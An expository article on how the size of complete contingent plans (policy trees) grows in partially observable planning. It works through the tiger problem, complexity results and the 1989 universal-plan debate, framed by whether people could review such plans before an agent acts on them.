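# The Size of Complete Contingent Plans Under Partial Observability, and Whether People Could Review Them

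## Hidden states, observations and plans

Planning means choosing actions before taking them. In the simplest case, the planner knows how the world starts out and what every action will do, so the plan is a list of actions. Few agents know this much. A robot in an office building may be unable to tell two identical corridors apart, and a doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease itself. The right next step then depends on what the agent has observed so far, so a plan written in advance needs a branch for each thing the agent might observe. Some proposals for supervising AI systems would require a person to approve the plan before the agent acts on it, which raises the question of how long a plan covering every possible observation would be.

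The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like factories and fleets. The earliest works that *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* cites for it are by Åström (1965) and Sondik (1971). Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in the 1990s, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman called the existing algorithms very inefficient in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. Engineers and scientists have since applied the model to robot navigation, medical treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and the control of invasive species, according to the survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

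### The parts of a POMDP

As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it, a POMDP has six parts:

- a finite set of states, the ways the world can be, of which exactly one holds at each step;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- rewards $R(s,a)$, the gain or loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$;
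- a finite set of observations;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The planner also sets a horizon, the number of steps for which the agent plans. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over those steps. With an infinite horizon, the planner usually shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the sum stays finite. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the past matters, the modeller can include the relevant part of it in the state, though this increases the number of states.

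One example is an office robot that fetches mail. When it checks the mailbox in the mailroom, its sensor reports mail 92% of the time if there is mail and 5% of the time if there is none. Anywhere else, the sensor always reports "no mail". A "no mail" report is therefore good evidence only in the mailroom, so the robot has to know where it is to interpret the report.

If the observation always equals the state, the problem is fully observable, and the agent can choose each action from the current state and the number of steps left. At the other extreme, if every state yields the same observation, the agent learns nothing as it acts and can do equally well by fixing its list of actions at the start. Other POMDPs lie between these extremes. The model does not separate sensing from other actions. Walking forward may bring the robot nearer to its goal, and it may also reveal, through a crash,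 that the robot is in a dead end.

The model assumes that the planner has complete and correct probabilities. This idealisation matters to anyone who has to approve a plan, because a plan that is excellent in the model can be poor in a world that the model describes badly.

### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is the usual small example and can be worked by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening does not move the tiger, and the agent then hears it on either the left or the right. This observation is correct 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random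 door.

The agent can base its actions only on its history, the series of its own actions and observations up to the present step, so a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish the history from the system trajectory, the series of states that the world actually passed through. Someone who judges the agent's performance cares about the trajectory, for example whether the tiger was there.

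The latest observation alone is a poor basis for choosing an action. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot relying on it would act the same way in every corridor that looks the same. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that, in general, the best action may depend on the entire history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

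### Belief states and how to update them

The agent can at least avoid storing the history word for word. It can keep a belief state instead: a probability for each state of the world, given everything so far. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the past would help it to predict the world or to earn more. Given the old belief $b$, an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

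$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state $s'$, before accounting for the observation. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ weights this by the probability of observing $o$ in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the tiger problem, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so both probabilities are still 0.5 before the agent accounts for the sound. The weight for "tiger left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and the weight for "tiger right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The weights add up to 0.5, so the belief that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the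 belief rises to about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two weights are equal and the belief returns to 0.5, with two points lost from listening twice.

Whether it should open a door follows from these numbers. With belief $b$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door earns $10b - 100(1-b)$ on average:

| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff of opening the right door |
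|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 |

On the last step, listening gives a reward of −1, so opening a door is better only when the agent's belief that it is the right one exceeds 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues show that with two steps left, the agent does best to listen whatever it believes. Opening a door resets the tiger, after which the agent can do no better on the final step than listen. It therefore loses nothing by listening first and opening a door afterwards, when it is better informed.

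The sum in the formula matters when the state also changes. In another example from the same paper, an agent is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at either end stops it. The agent initially assigns probability one third to each square other than the goal. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 on the first square, 0.45 on the second and 0.45 on the fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is fairly sure that it is on the fourth square, even though its two observations were identical.

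### A plan, a policy, a planner and a run

Writers in the field use "plan" and "policy" loosely, and Boutilier and colleagues treat them as synonyms for a course of action. Discussing length requires distinguishing a plan from a policy, and both from two other things.

A policy is the rule itself, however it is written or stored. In the tiger problem with three steps, an optimal policy is to listen twice, then open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side and listen again if they didn't. Its average total reward is 2.72. The sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and opening the door then brings about 6.7 on average. The first two listens subtract 2, and the third subtracts 1 more when the sounds disagree.

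A plan is a policy written out. A contingent plan has branches that depend on observations, and a complete contingent plan has a branch for every observation that can occur. Written as a complete contingent plan, the three-step policy has seven entries: one for the start, one for each possible first sound, and one for each of the four possible pairs of sounds. But the previous paragraph stated the same policy in one English sentence. A plan's length can therefore mean its length with every branch written out or its length in the best notation anyone could devise, and the two can differ greatly.

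A planner is a separate program that takes a model as input and computes a policy, or just the next action. Kaelbling and colleagues print one for fully observable problems in about ten lines, and the outer loop of their POMDP planner is no longer. A person could read such a program and still not know which door the agent will open, because the program works that out only when it runs on a particular model. Running it can take so much computation that in 1998 even Kaelbling and colleagues' improved algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

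(The line between plans and programs does blur in one place. For some problems with an infinite horizon, the best behaviour requires counting without limit, and no finite diagram of branches and loops can hold it. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that "in the limit, a plan is actually a program". That program turns histories into actions, though. A planner turns models into policies.)

A run is one history that took place. A three-step run contains three actions and the observations that came with them, and even a thousand-step run fits in a small file. But a run is weak evidence about the policy that produced it. Suppose the log shows that the agent listened, heard left, listened, heard left, opened the right door and found the reward. The careful policy, worth 2.72, could produce this log, but so could the policy "listen twice, then open the right door regardless", which loses 47 on average.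 The two policies differ only in what they do after other observations.

### Complexity classes, and what "unless" means

Proofs about the length of plans use complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For a POMDP, the input is the tables of probabilities and rewards together with the horizon, and the problem is usually the yes-or-no question of whether some policy earns at least a given amount of reward.

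Fully observable planning is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Exponential time grows much faster. For an input of size 50, the cube is 125,000, while 2 to the power 50 is more than a quadrillion.

NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. Planning without observations is in NP when the horizon is modest. The proof is the plan itself, a list of actions that is easy to review, and the checker computes its expected reward step by step.

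PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A typical PSPACE problem resembles a game, where the question is whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on to the end. Partially observable planning similarly alternates between actions and observations. Between NP and PSPACE lies the polynomial hierarchy, whose levels allow only a fixed number of these alternations. Its second level, written $\Sigma_2^P$, covers questions with two, of the form "is there a short X such that, for every short Y, a quick check succeeds?" An example is whether there is a short plan that works against every course of events. Above PSPACE are the problems solvable in exponential time, and above those are the problems solvable in exponential space.

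A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that planning over a finite horizon is P-complete with full observation, NP-complete with none, and PSPACE-complete with partial observation. An agent with some information poses a harder problem than an agent with none because using the information requires a plan that branches, while the blind agent's plan is only a list of actions.

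These labels depend on how the modeller describes the problem. Boutilier and colleagues note that $n$ yes-or-no features describe $2^n$ states, so a description by features can be exponentially shorter than a table of states. When the problem's size is measured by the shorter description, planning is PSPACE-complete even with a known starting state and fully predictable actions, and the plan may be exponentially long.

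A solution can be hard to find but short to write, like a forgotten password. A PSPACE-completeness result therefore does not by itself show that good policies are long. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis needed a further theorem, which Golowich and colleagues restate, to show that polynomial space does not suffice to describe optimal policies in general unless PSPACE equals $\Sigma_2^P$.

The theorem is conditional because nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, although theorists have known since the 1960s that P is smaller than exponential time. If someone found a short notation for the optimal policies of all POMDPs, it would follow that every game-like question, with any number of alternations, reduces to a question with two alternations. Complexity theorists have looked for collapses of this sort for decades without finding one, and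 nearly all of them expect that none exists. This is strong evidence that the classes differ, of roughly the kind on which modern cryptography also relies.

The strength of such a result depends on the assumption behind the "unless". For a theorem on planning time, Golowich and colleagues assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain logic puzzles in NP take exponential time to solve. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so it is easier to doubt. For near-optimal policies, they assume that the exponential hierarchy, the counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy for exponential time, does not collapse.

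All of these theorems also concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works for every POMDP, but they do not determine how long a good policy is for the particular problem a reviewer is considering. For example, the optimal three-step policy for the tiger problem can be stated in one sentence.

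## How fast a complete contingent plan grows

Adding a fourth step to the written-out tiger policy would increase its entries from seven to fifteen. A plan written out this way is a policy tree, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe as "a complete recipe for t steps of conditional behavior". Each node is an action, and each edge below it is an observation the agent might make next. The agent starts at the top, takes the action there, follows the edge that matches what it observes, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom.

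The tree for the tiger policy has "listen" as its top node. One edge leads down from it for a sound on the left and another for a sound on the right, and each leads to another "listen" node. Those two nodes also have two edges each, so the bottom row has four nodes, which from left to right are "open the right door", "listen", "listen" and "open the left door".

### The number of nodes in one tree

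The top row has one node, because the agent has observed nothing before its first action. With $|O|$ possible observations, the second row has $|O|$ nodes, the third has $|O|^2$, and row $t$ has $|O|^{t-1}$. The observation after the last action adds nothing, since no action follows it. A tree for horizon $T$ therefore has

$$N = 1 + |O| + |O|^2 + \dots + |O|^{T-1} = \frac{|O|^T - 1}{|O| - 1}$$

nodes. To get the fraction, multiply the sum by $|O|$ and subtract the original sum. Everything cancels except $|O|^T$ and 1, so $(|O|-1)N = |O|^T - 1$. (With only one possible observation the fraction is undefined, and the tree is simply a list of $T$ actions.)

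The tiger problem has two observations, so complete plans for horizons of 2, 3 and 4 have 3, 7 and 15 nodes. With ten observations and ten steps, a plan tree has 1,111,111,111 nodes, a billion of them in the last step. Each further step multiplies the size by about ten.

If an agent has $n$ sensors that each report yes or no, every combination of reports is a separate observation, so there are $2^n$ of them. Ten such sensors give 1,024 observations, and a plan for just three steps has 1,049,601 nodes. Nearly all the nodes in a $T$-step plan are in its bottom row, which has $2^{n(T-1)}$ nodes. Adding an eleventh sensor therefore multiplies the size of a three-step plan by about four and the size of a ten-step plan by about 512.

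The number of available actions does not appear in the formula because the plan contains only one action at each node.

### The number of different trees

The number of actions does determine how many different plans there are. Each of the $N$ nodes can hold any of the $|A|$ actions, so there are $|A|^N$ trees. For the three actions of the tiger problem, this gives:

| Horizon | Nodes in one tree | Different trees |
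|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about $10^{488}$ |

The size of one tree is exponential in the horizon. The number of trees is doubly exponential, because the exponent $N$ itself grows exponentially. Someone reviewing a proposed plan has to check the nodes of one tree. The number of trees affects the planner, which has to find a good one among them.

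A planner can avoid listing all the trees. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2018), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, study problems in which several agents each follow their own tree. They represent a tree as the set of paths from its top to each of its nodes. The three-step tiger problem has only 129 possible paths (3 of one action, 18 of two and 108 of three), and each tree consists of seven of them. They solved a two-agent tiger problem with horizon 4 in 72 seconds, where earlier programs took hours. However, each selected path corresponds to one node of the tree, so the faster search does not make the plan any shorter.

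Some works give larger counts because they define a policy on histories that include the agent's own actions. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) counts $(|A||O|)^t$ histories at step $t$, starting from $t=0$. For three steps of the tiger problem, that gives 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 histories, and $3^{43}$ policies instead of 2,187. Most of the extra entries are for histories the agent could reach only by departing from its own policy, so a tree leaves them out.

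### What makes the tree smaller

The formula for $N$ assumes that every observation can follow every action, which is often false. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) gives the example of robots that turn away from an entrance door and are then very unlikely to see it at the next step. If a model has ten observations but only two can occur after any given action, a ten-step tree shrinks from 1,111,111,111 nodes to 1,023. But a complete plan can leave out only impossible observations, so if there is even a small chance of seeing the door, the plan needs a branch for it.

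Noise makes more sequences of observations possible. If the agent in the tiger problem heard perfectly, the second sound would always match the first, so the seven-node tree would lose two nodes. Because the agent mishears 15% of the time, all four pairs of sounds can occur.

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result and one observation in each state. Even if the agent doesn't know where it starts, each possible initial state leads along a single path through the tree, so the tree has at most as many leaves as there are initial states. With 1,000 initial states and ten steps, it has at most 10,000 nodes, however many observations there are. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) uses a more general form of this argument. For any set of nodes in which none lies below another, the numbers of possible states at each node add up to at most the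 number of initial states.

This limits the width of the tree but not its height. According to *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012), the plan for a deterministic problem without observations is a single path, and in some problems part of that path is exponentially long. Optimal policies have polynomial size if the model has polynomial diameter, which roughly means the agent never needs very many steps to get from one belief state to another.

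Different histories can also lead to the same belief state. In the tiger problem, "left, right" and "right, left" both bring the belief back to 0.5, so the rest of the plan can be the same after either. While the agent only listens, its belief depends on how many sounds came from each side, not on their order, so after nine sounds there are 512 histories but only ten belief states. Merging branches that reach the same belief at the same step reduces ten steps of listening from 1,023 nodes to 55. In problems where the state changes between observations, the order usually matters, and different histories lead to exactly the same belief less often.

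*Computing Contingent Plans via Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Muise, Belle and McIlraith, 2014) measures how much merging shrinks a plan. Its planner keeps only the facts that matter for the rest of the plan, so it can merge histories even when their belief states differ. One test problem is a chain of places joined by pairs of roads. Snow blocks exactly one road in each pair, and the agent can check a road only when standing next to it. For 15 pairs there are $2^{15}$ = 32,768 initial states, and the full tree has a separate ending for each. With 32,767 checks and 65,534 drives, the tree has 131,069 nodes, which is the number the planner produced with merging switched off. With merging switched on, the plan has 46 nodes, made up of a check and two possible drives for each pair and one ending, because it no longer matters which road was open once the agent has passed a pair.

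| Problem | Nodes without merging | Nodes with merging |
|---|---|---|
| Road chain, 10 pairs | 4,093 | 31 |
| Road chain, 15 pairs | 131,069 | 46 |
| Road chain, 20 pairs | ran out of memory | 61 |
| Finding doors in walls (doors-9) | 53,942 | 28,442 |
| Sorting coloured balls (cballs-4-3) | 899,442 | 671,988 |

How much merging saves depends heavily on the problem. In the ball problem, the agent doesn't know where the balls are or what colour they have, and merging removes only a quarter of the nodes. The saving may be small partly because the planner misses some possible merges, as Muise and colleagues note. All these problems also have deterministic actions and noiseless sensors, which keep their trees small for the number of steps they take, even before merging.

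### Policies defined on belief states

Another way to avoid the tree is to store an action for each belief state. This doesn't make the plan worse, since the belief state is a sufficient statistic for the past actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues treat the belief states as the states of a new, fully observable problem, whose optimal policy is also optimal for the original POMDP.

The difficulty is the number of belief states. When beliefs are probabilities, there are infinitely many, even with two states, because the belief that the tiger is on the left can be any number from 0 to 1. But nearby beliefs usually call for the same plan. With two steps left in the tiger problem, five ranges are enough:

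| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Best two-step plan |
|---|---|
| below 0.02 | listen, then open the left door |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | listen, then open the left door after a sound on the right, otherwise listen again |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | listen twice |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | listen, then open the right door after a sound on the left, otherwise listen again |
| above 0.98 | listen, then open the right door |

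So the planner needs only 5 of the 27 two-step trees. It can build the three-step trees by choosing a top action and one of these five trees for each observation, which gives $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ candidates instead of 2,187. In general, if $M$ trees remain at one step, there are $|A| M^{|O|}$ candidates at the next. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that the number of ranges can still grow doubly exponentially with time. Kaelbling and colleagues report that in practice most trees are useless, as they are here.

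Even when the planner keeps only a few trees per agent, the number of observations, $|O|$, remains in the exponent. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* considers two agents, each with 2 actions and 5 observations. If the planner keeps five trees per agent, it has to compare $(2 \times 5^5)^2$ = 39,062,500 pairs of trees at each step.

Without probabilities, a belief state is the set of states that the agent considers possible. Any nonempty set of states can be a belief state, so $|S|$ states give $2^{|S|} - 1$ belief states. Ten states give 1,023 and twenty give 1,048,575. If $n$ yes-or-no features describe each state, there are $2^n$ states and $2^{2^n} - 1$ belief states, which is more than four billion for five features.

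Full observation removes this problem because the agent is always certain of the state. Only $|S|$ belief states can occur, so a table of $T \times |S|$ entries, with one action for each state at each step, is enough. With ten states and ten steps, the table has 100 entries, while a policy tree with the same ten states as observations would have 1,111,111,111 nodes. Boutilier and colleagues explain that $|S|$ entries suffice when the horizon is infinite and the planner discounts later rewards, because the number of steps left is always the same. The table also covers states that the agent can never reach from its starting point.

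### Deciding whether a sure plan exists

Rintanen proved that deciding whether a plan exists that is sure to reach a given goal is complete for 2-EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in doubly exponential time. The input describes the world by yes-or-no variables, some of which the agent can observe, and lists the actions, the possible initial states and the goal. Actions may have several possible results, without probabilities. Because 2-EXP has been proved larger than P, it follows without further assumptions that no method is fast in the worst case.

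Half of the proof, that the problem is in 2-EXP, follows from the size of belief space. If we treat each belief state as a state that the agent can observe, the problem becomes fully observed, and fully observed problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. There are $2^{2^n}$ belief states, so this takes doubly exponential time.

Rintanen shows that contingent planning under partial observability is as hard as any problem in 2-EXP by turning a computation into a planning problem. The computation runs on an alternating Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At some steps the machine succeeds if at least one of its possible next moves leads to success, and at others only if all of them do. Given an exponentially long tape, such machines can solve exactly the problems in 2-EXP.

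Branching represents the alternation. Where one good move is enough, the planning problem has a separate action for each move, and the planner picks one. Where all moves have to succeed, a single action has an unpredictable result. The agent observes which move happened, and the plan needs a branch for each.

Hidden states take care of the tape. It has exponentially many cells, far too many to give each a variable. Rintanen's planning problem keeps track of just one cell, and the agent doesn't know which. Every action is specific to the symbol that is supposed to be under the machine's reading head. If the plan is wrong about the symbol in any cell, there is a possible initial state in which that cell is the tracked one, and there the action fails. A plan that is sure to work must therefore be right about every cell, even though the planning problem stores only one. (Plans may also contain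 loops, such as throwing a die until it shows six. Rintanen uses the same trick with a hidden digit of a step counter to rule out plans that loop forever.)

His results for the other cases show how much each ingredient adds. They apply when there may be several initial states:

| What the agent observes | Actions with one result | Actions with several possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP (exponential time) |
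| Nothing | EXPSPACE (exponential memory) | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Branching alone raises the difficulty of planning from PSPACE to EXP, and hidden states alone raise it to EXPSPACE. With both, it reaches 2-EXP. If actions are deterministic, planning under partial observation falls back to EXPSPACE because the branches divide the initial states among them, which also limits the number of leaves in the tree.

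A single run of such a plan can also last up to about $2^{2^n}$ steps without returning to the same belief state. For ten variables, that is a 309-digit number. Even so, a short rule can sometimes describe a very large tree.

The problem gets harder when success doesn't have to be certain. If a plan may be of any length and only has to succeed with some minimum probability, such as 0.9, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists, even for an agent that observes nothing. Choosing just the next action is as hard as finding a complete plan. Rintanen explains why in a conference tutorial, *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling* (2016): an agent can choose a first action that keeps success certain only if a complete plan exists.

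## Universal plans and solved games

A table with one action for every state is enough when the agent can see the state, but for a world of $n$ yes-or-no features the table has $2^n$ entries. In 1989, *AI Magazine* published a dispute about whether an agent could ever store such a table. The dispute was about fully observed worlds, so it covers only the plan size that comes from the number of states, and not what hidden states add.

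Marcel Schoppers introduced the idea of a universal plan in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987). He gave his planner a goal but no starting state, so it could not commit to one series of actions and instead worked out a reaction to each situation it anticipated. He thought of the resulting plan as a compact representation of every ordinary plan for reaching the goal. The robot's actions depend on how the world behaves during execution. In his example, a baby wanders among the robot's building blocks and sometimes knocks them over or moves them. His thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989), compares these plans to process control programs, the software that runs industrial plants.

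### Ginsberg's counting argument

Matthew Ginsberg thought that universal plans would be far too large. *Universal Planning* (1989) defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions. Primitive actions are ones the agent can carry out at once, so "think about it and then decide" does not count. Ginsberg ignores the computation needed to produce the plan and considers only how much space it would take.

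His robot has $n$ sensors that each report yes or no, and $a$ actuators that are each on or off. He assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then $2^n$ situations, with $2^a$ possible responses to each, so the number of different universal plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}.$$

Nobody has to store a plan as a table, so Ginsberg also counts the plans that a circuit of logic gates could describe. Each gate has two inputs and one output, which allows 16 types of gate. To specify a circuit with $g$ gates, a designer chooses a type for each gate and a source for each of the $2g$ gate inputs and $a$ actuators. The source can be any gate or any sensor. There are therefore at most

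$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits. Each circuit describes one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

With ten sensors and one actuator, there are $2^{1024}$ plans but at most about $2^{797}$ circuits of 50 gates. Fewer than one plan in $10^{68}$ fits into such a circuit. Setting the two formulas equal gives the number of gates below which most plans have no circuit:

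| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed, with one actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 20 million |

The table also shows that a less precise plan, in which the robot moves 1.5 inches instead of the perfect plan's 1.6, would not avoid exponential growth. The number of gates grows exponentially even in the least precise case, a single actuator, where the circuit decides only whether to act.

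This arithmetic applies to plans picked at random. Ginsberg must also assume that the plans agents need are no easier to compress than random ones. He supports this with examples. One is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", where the blocks can start in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Another is a winning combination in chess. A human player can assume that the opponent will save the queen and work out the rest later if that proves wrong, but a universal plan needs an answer to every reply, good or bad. Moving one piece by one square can also change the right answer completely.

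Ginsberg takes his best example, a baby who interferes with a robot, from Schoppers. Suppose the robot puts down one block and goes to fetch another, and the baby moves the first. A simple rule would have the robot put it back, and the baby would move it again. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice may even depend on whose baby it is, since people can discipline their own more effectively. Ginsberg concludes that an agent has "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

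He does not object to planning in advance for every reasonably likely contingency, or even the vaguely likely ones, provided that the agent can replan when something else happens. He also accepts approximate universal plans for activities such as walking, where speed matters more than thought. He notices that his counting argument threatens his own position, because a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He responds with the intuition that people solve planning problems by working out what to do and that a machine could do the same, though he calls this argument delicate.

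### Caches, variables and Blockhead

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes a universal plan as a cache, a store of answers computed earlier, which takes up space but saves the agent time when it has to respond. Schoppers finds it undesirable for an agent either to store everything or to work everything out afresh, but he defends using more space than Ginsberg would.

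Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) disputed the arithmetic by rejecting its assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. He estimated that an average plan for a world with $w$ possible states needs on the order of $w/\log w$ gates. If $w = 2^n$, where $n$ is the number of sensors, this is still exponential in $n$. But universal plans for stacking $N$ blocks grow only as $N^3$, although there are about $N^N$ states. With nine blocks, $N^N$ is 387,420,489 and $N^3$ is 729.

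Schoppers traces the difference to variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of block $x$, take it off" applies to any block, so the plan needs only one copy of it. His general estimate for plans with variables is

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{w}{\log w}\right)^{1/\log_p(p+(b-1)v)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the number of preconditions of each action, $v$ is how many of these bring in a new variable, and $b$ is the number of objects that a variable can stand for. Without variables, $v$ is 0 and the exponent is 1, so nothing changes. With two preconditions, one of which brings in a variable that can stand for 15 objects, the exponent is $1/\log_2 16 = 1/4$. For a world of a trillion states, that reduces an estimate of about 25 billion to about 400, leaving constant factors aside.

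David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT who had himself argued that classical planning was infeasible, was defending Pengi rather than universal plans. Pengi was a program he had written with Philip Agre to play a video game, and Ginsberg had classed it as an approximate universal plan. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objects that the counting argument applies to any computation. It would also show that vision is impossible, because most functions of a million pixels need exponentially large circuits. Vision is possible because the functions it needs are far from random. Chapman adds that Pengi, unlike a universal plan, has memory, so it can respond differently to identical sensor readings.

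To make the point concrete, he spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. Its decision-making part is a circuit of 152 gates, connected to a simulated visual system that can place a few markers on the scene and move them about. It works as follows:

1. It marks any block, moves the marker down to the table and then jumps right until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
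2. It finds another block with the same letter.
3. It moves a marker up from that block to the top of the pile above it. If anything is on the block, it puts the top item on the table, and repeats this until the block is clear.
4. It puts the block on the copy, moves the first marker up by one block, and goes back to step 2. If there is no block there, it has finished.

Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have 45! ≈ $10^{56}$ arrangements, and reports that it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit is small because it uses almost none of the information about the arrangement. To dig out a block, it only needs to detect that something is on top, whatever it is. The four steps above describe the whole policy, and a reader can see why it works.

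But the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which does much of the processing. Ginsberg had already made this complaint about Nils Nilsson's earlier solution to the fruitcake problem, in which sensors reported directly how much of "fruitcake" was finished and which block to move next. The complaint is weaker against Blockhead, because its visual system finds, marks and follows objects, which is useful in many tasks. Chapman admits that the simulated eye reads the blocks' positions from the program's own data, and that the human visual system probably doesn't recognise letters as directly as Blockhead does. He also calls the problem trivial, and describes Pengi as tied to one domain, unable to improve with practice and blind to some new situations.

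*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) divides the field into pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, and cached plans, which cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thinks both critics would accept this division. His counting argument concerns only pure reactive plans.

In the original article, Ginsberg treated caches as a problem of data compression. He wrote that their supporters should show that an agent would have so many stored plans that it needs to compress them. The only result he knew of was in Schoppers's thesis, where a decision tree cut the time needed to find the right stored plan by about 30%. He thought this a small gain, since most of the computation goes into deciding what to do when no stored plan fits. He thought programs like Pengi were reasonable for video games, but pointed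 out that such an agent cannot do better by thinking for longer.

### Small plans that are also fast

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), thought that neither side had settled the question. Ginsberg's own remark about planners points to a gap in the counting argument. If a planning problem has a short description, so does a universal plan for it: "in each situation, run a planner on this problem and take the first step of its answer". The difficulty with this plan is its running time, so Jonsson and Bäckström limited running time as well as size.

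They also required a universal plan to be sound and complete. A sound plan chooses only actions that are possible in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. A complete plan leads an agent that follows it to the goal in a finite number of steps from any state from which the goal is reachable.

The limits on size and time are each easy to meet alone. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time finds the next action after at most $n$ tests, but it can have $2^n$ leaves. The planner has a fixed size and needs only polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time at every step.

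A planner used this way has to return the shortest possible plans, because otherwise the agent may never reach the goal. Jonsson and Bäckström give an example with two switches, $p$ and $q$, where the goal is to turn $p$ on. A planner that ignores plan length might return "turn $q$ off, then $p$ on" whenever $q$ is on, and "turn $q$ on, then $p$ on" whenever $q$ is off. Both plans work if the agent completes them, but an agent that takes only the first step and then replans will flip $q$ forever. If every plan is as short as possible, each step brings the agent one step closer to the goal.

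A policy is succinct if an agent can store it in polynomial space and compute the next action in polynomial time. Jonsson and Bäckström proved that, if the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, some planning problems have no succinct universal plan that is sound and complete. That assumption is somewhat stronger than the one Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis needed for POMDPs.

The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause is made up of three conditions, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds. There are only $(2n)^3 = 8n^3$ possible clauses, so a single planning problem can cover every puzzle with $n$ variables. The agent can set each variable once, and it can tick off a clause when one of its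 conditions holds. The goal is to have all $8n^3$ clauses ticked off. Jonsson and Bäckström pose a particular puzzle by starting the agent in a state where every clause that is not in the puzzle is already ticked off. The agent can then reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and it needs at most $8n^3 + 2n$ steps, which is 8,020 for ten variables.

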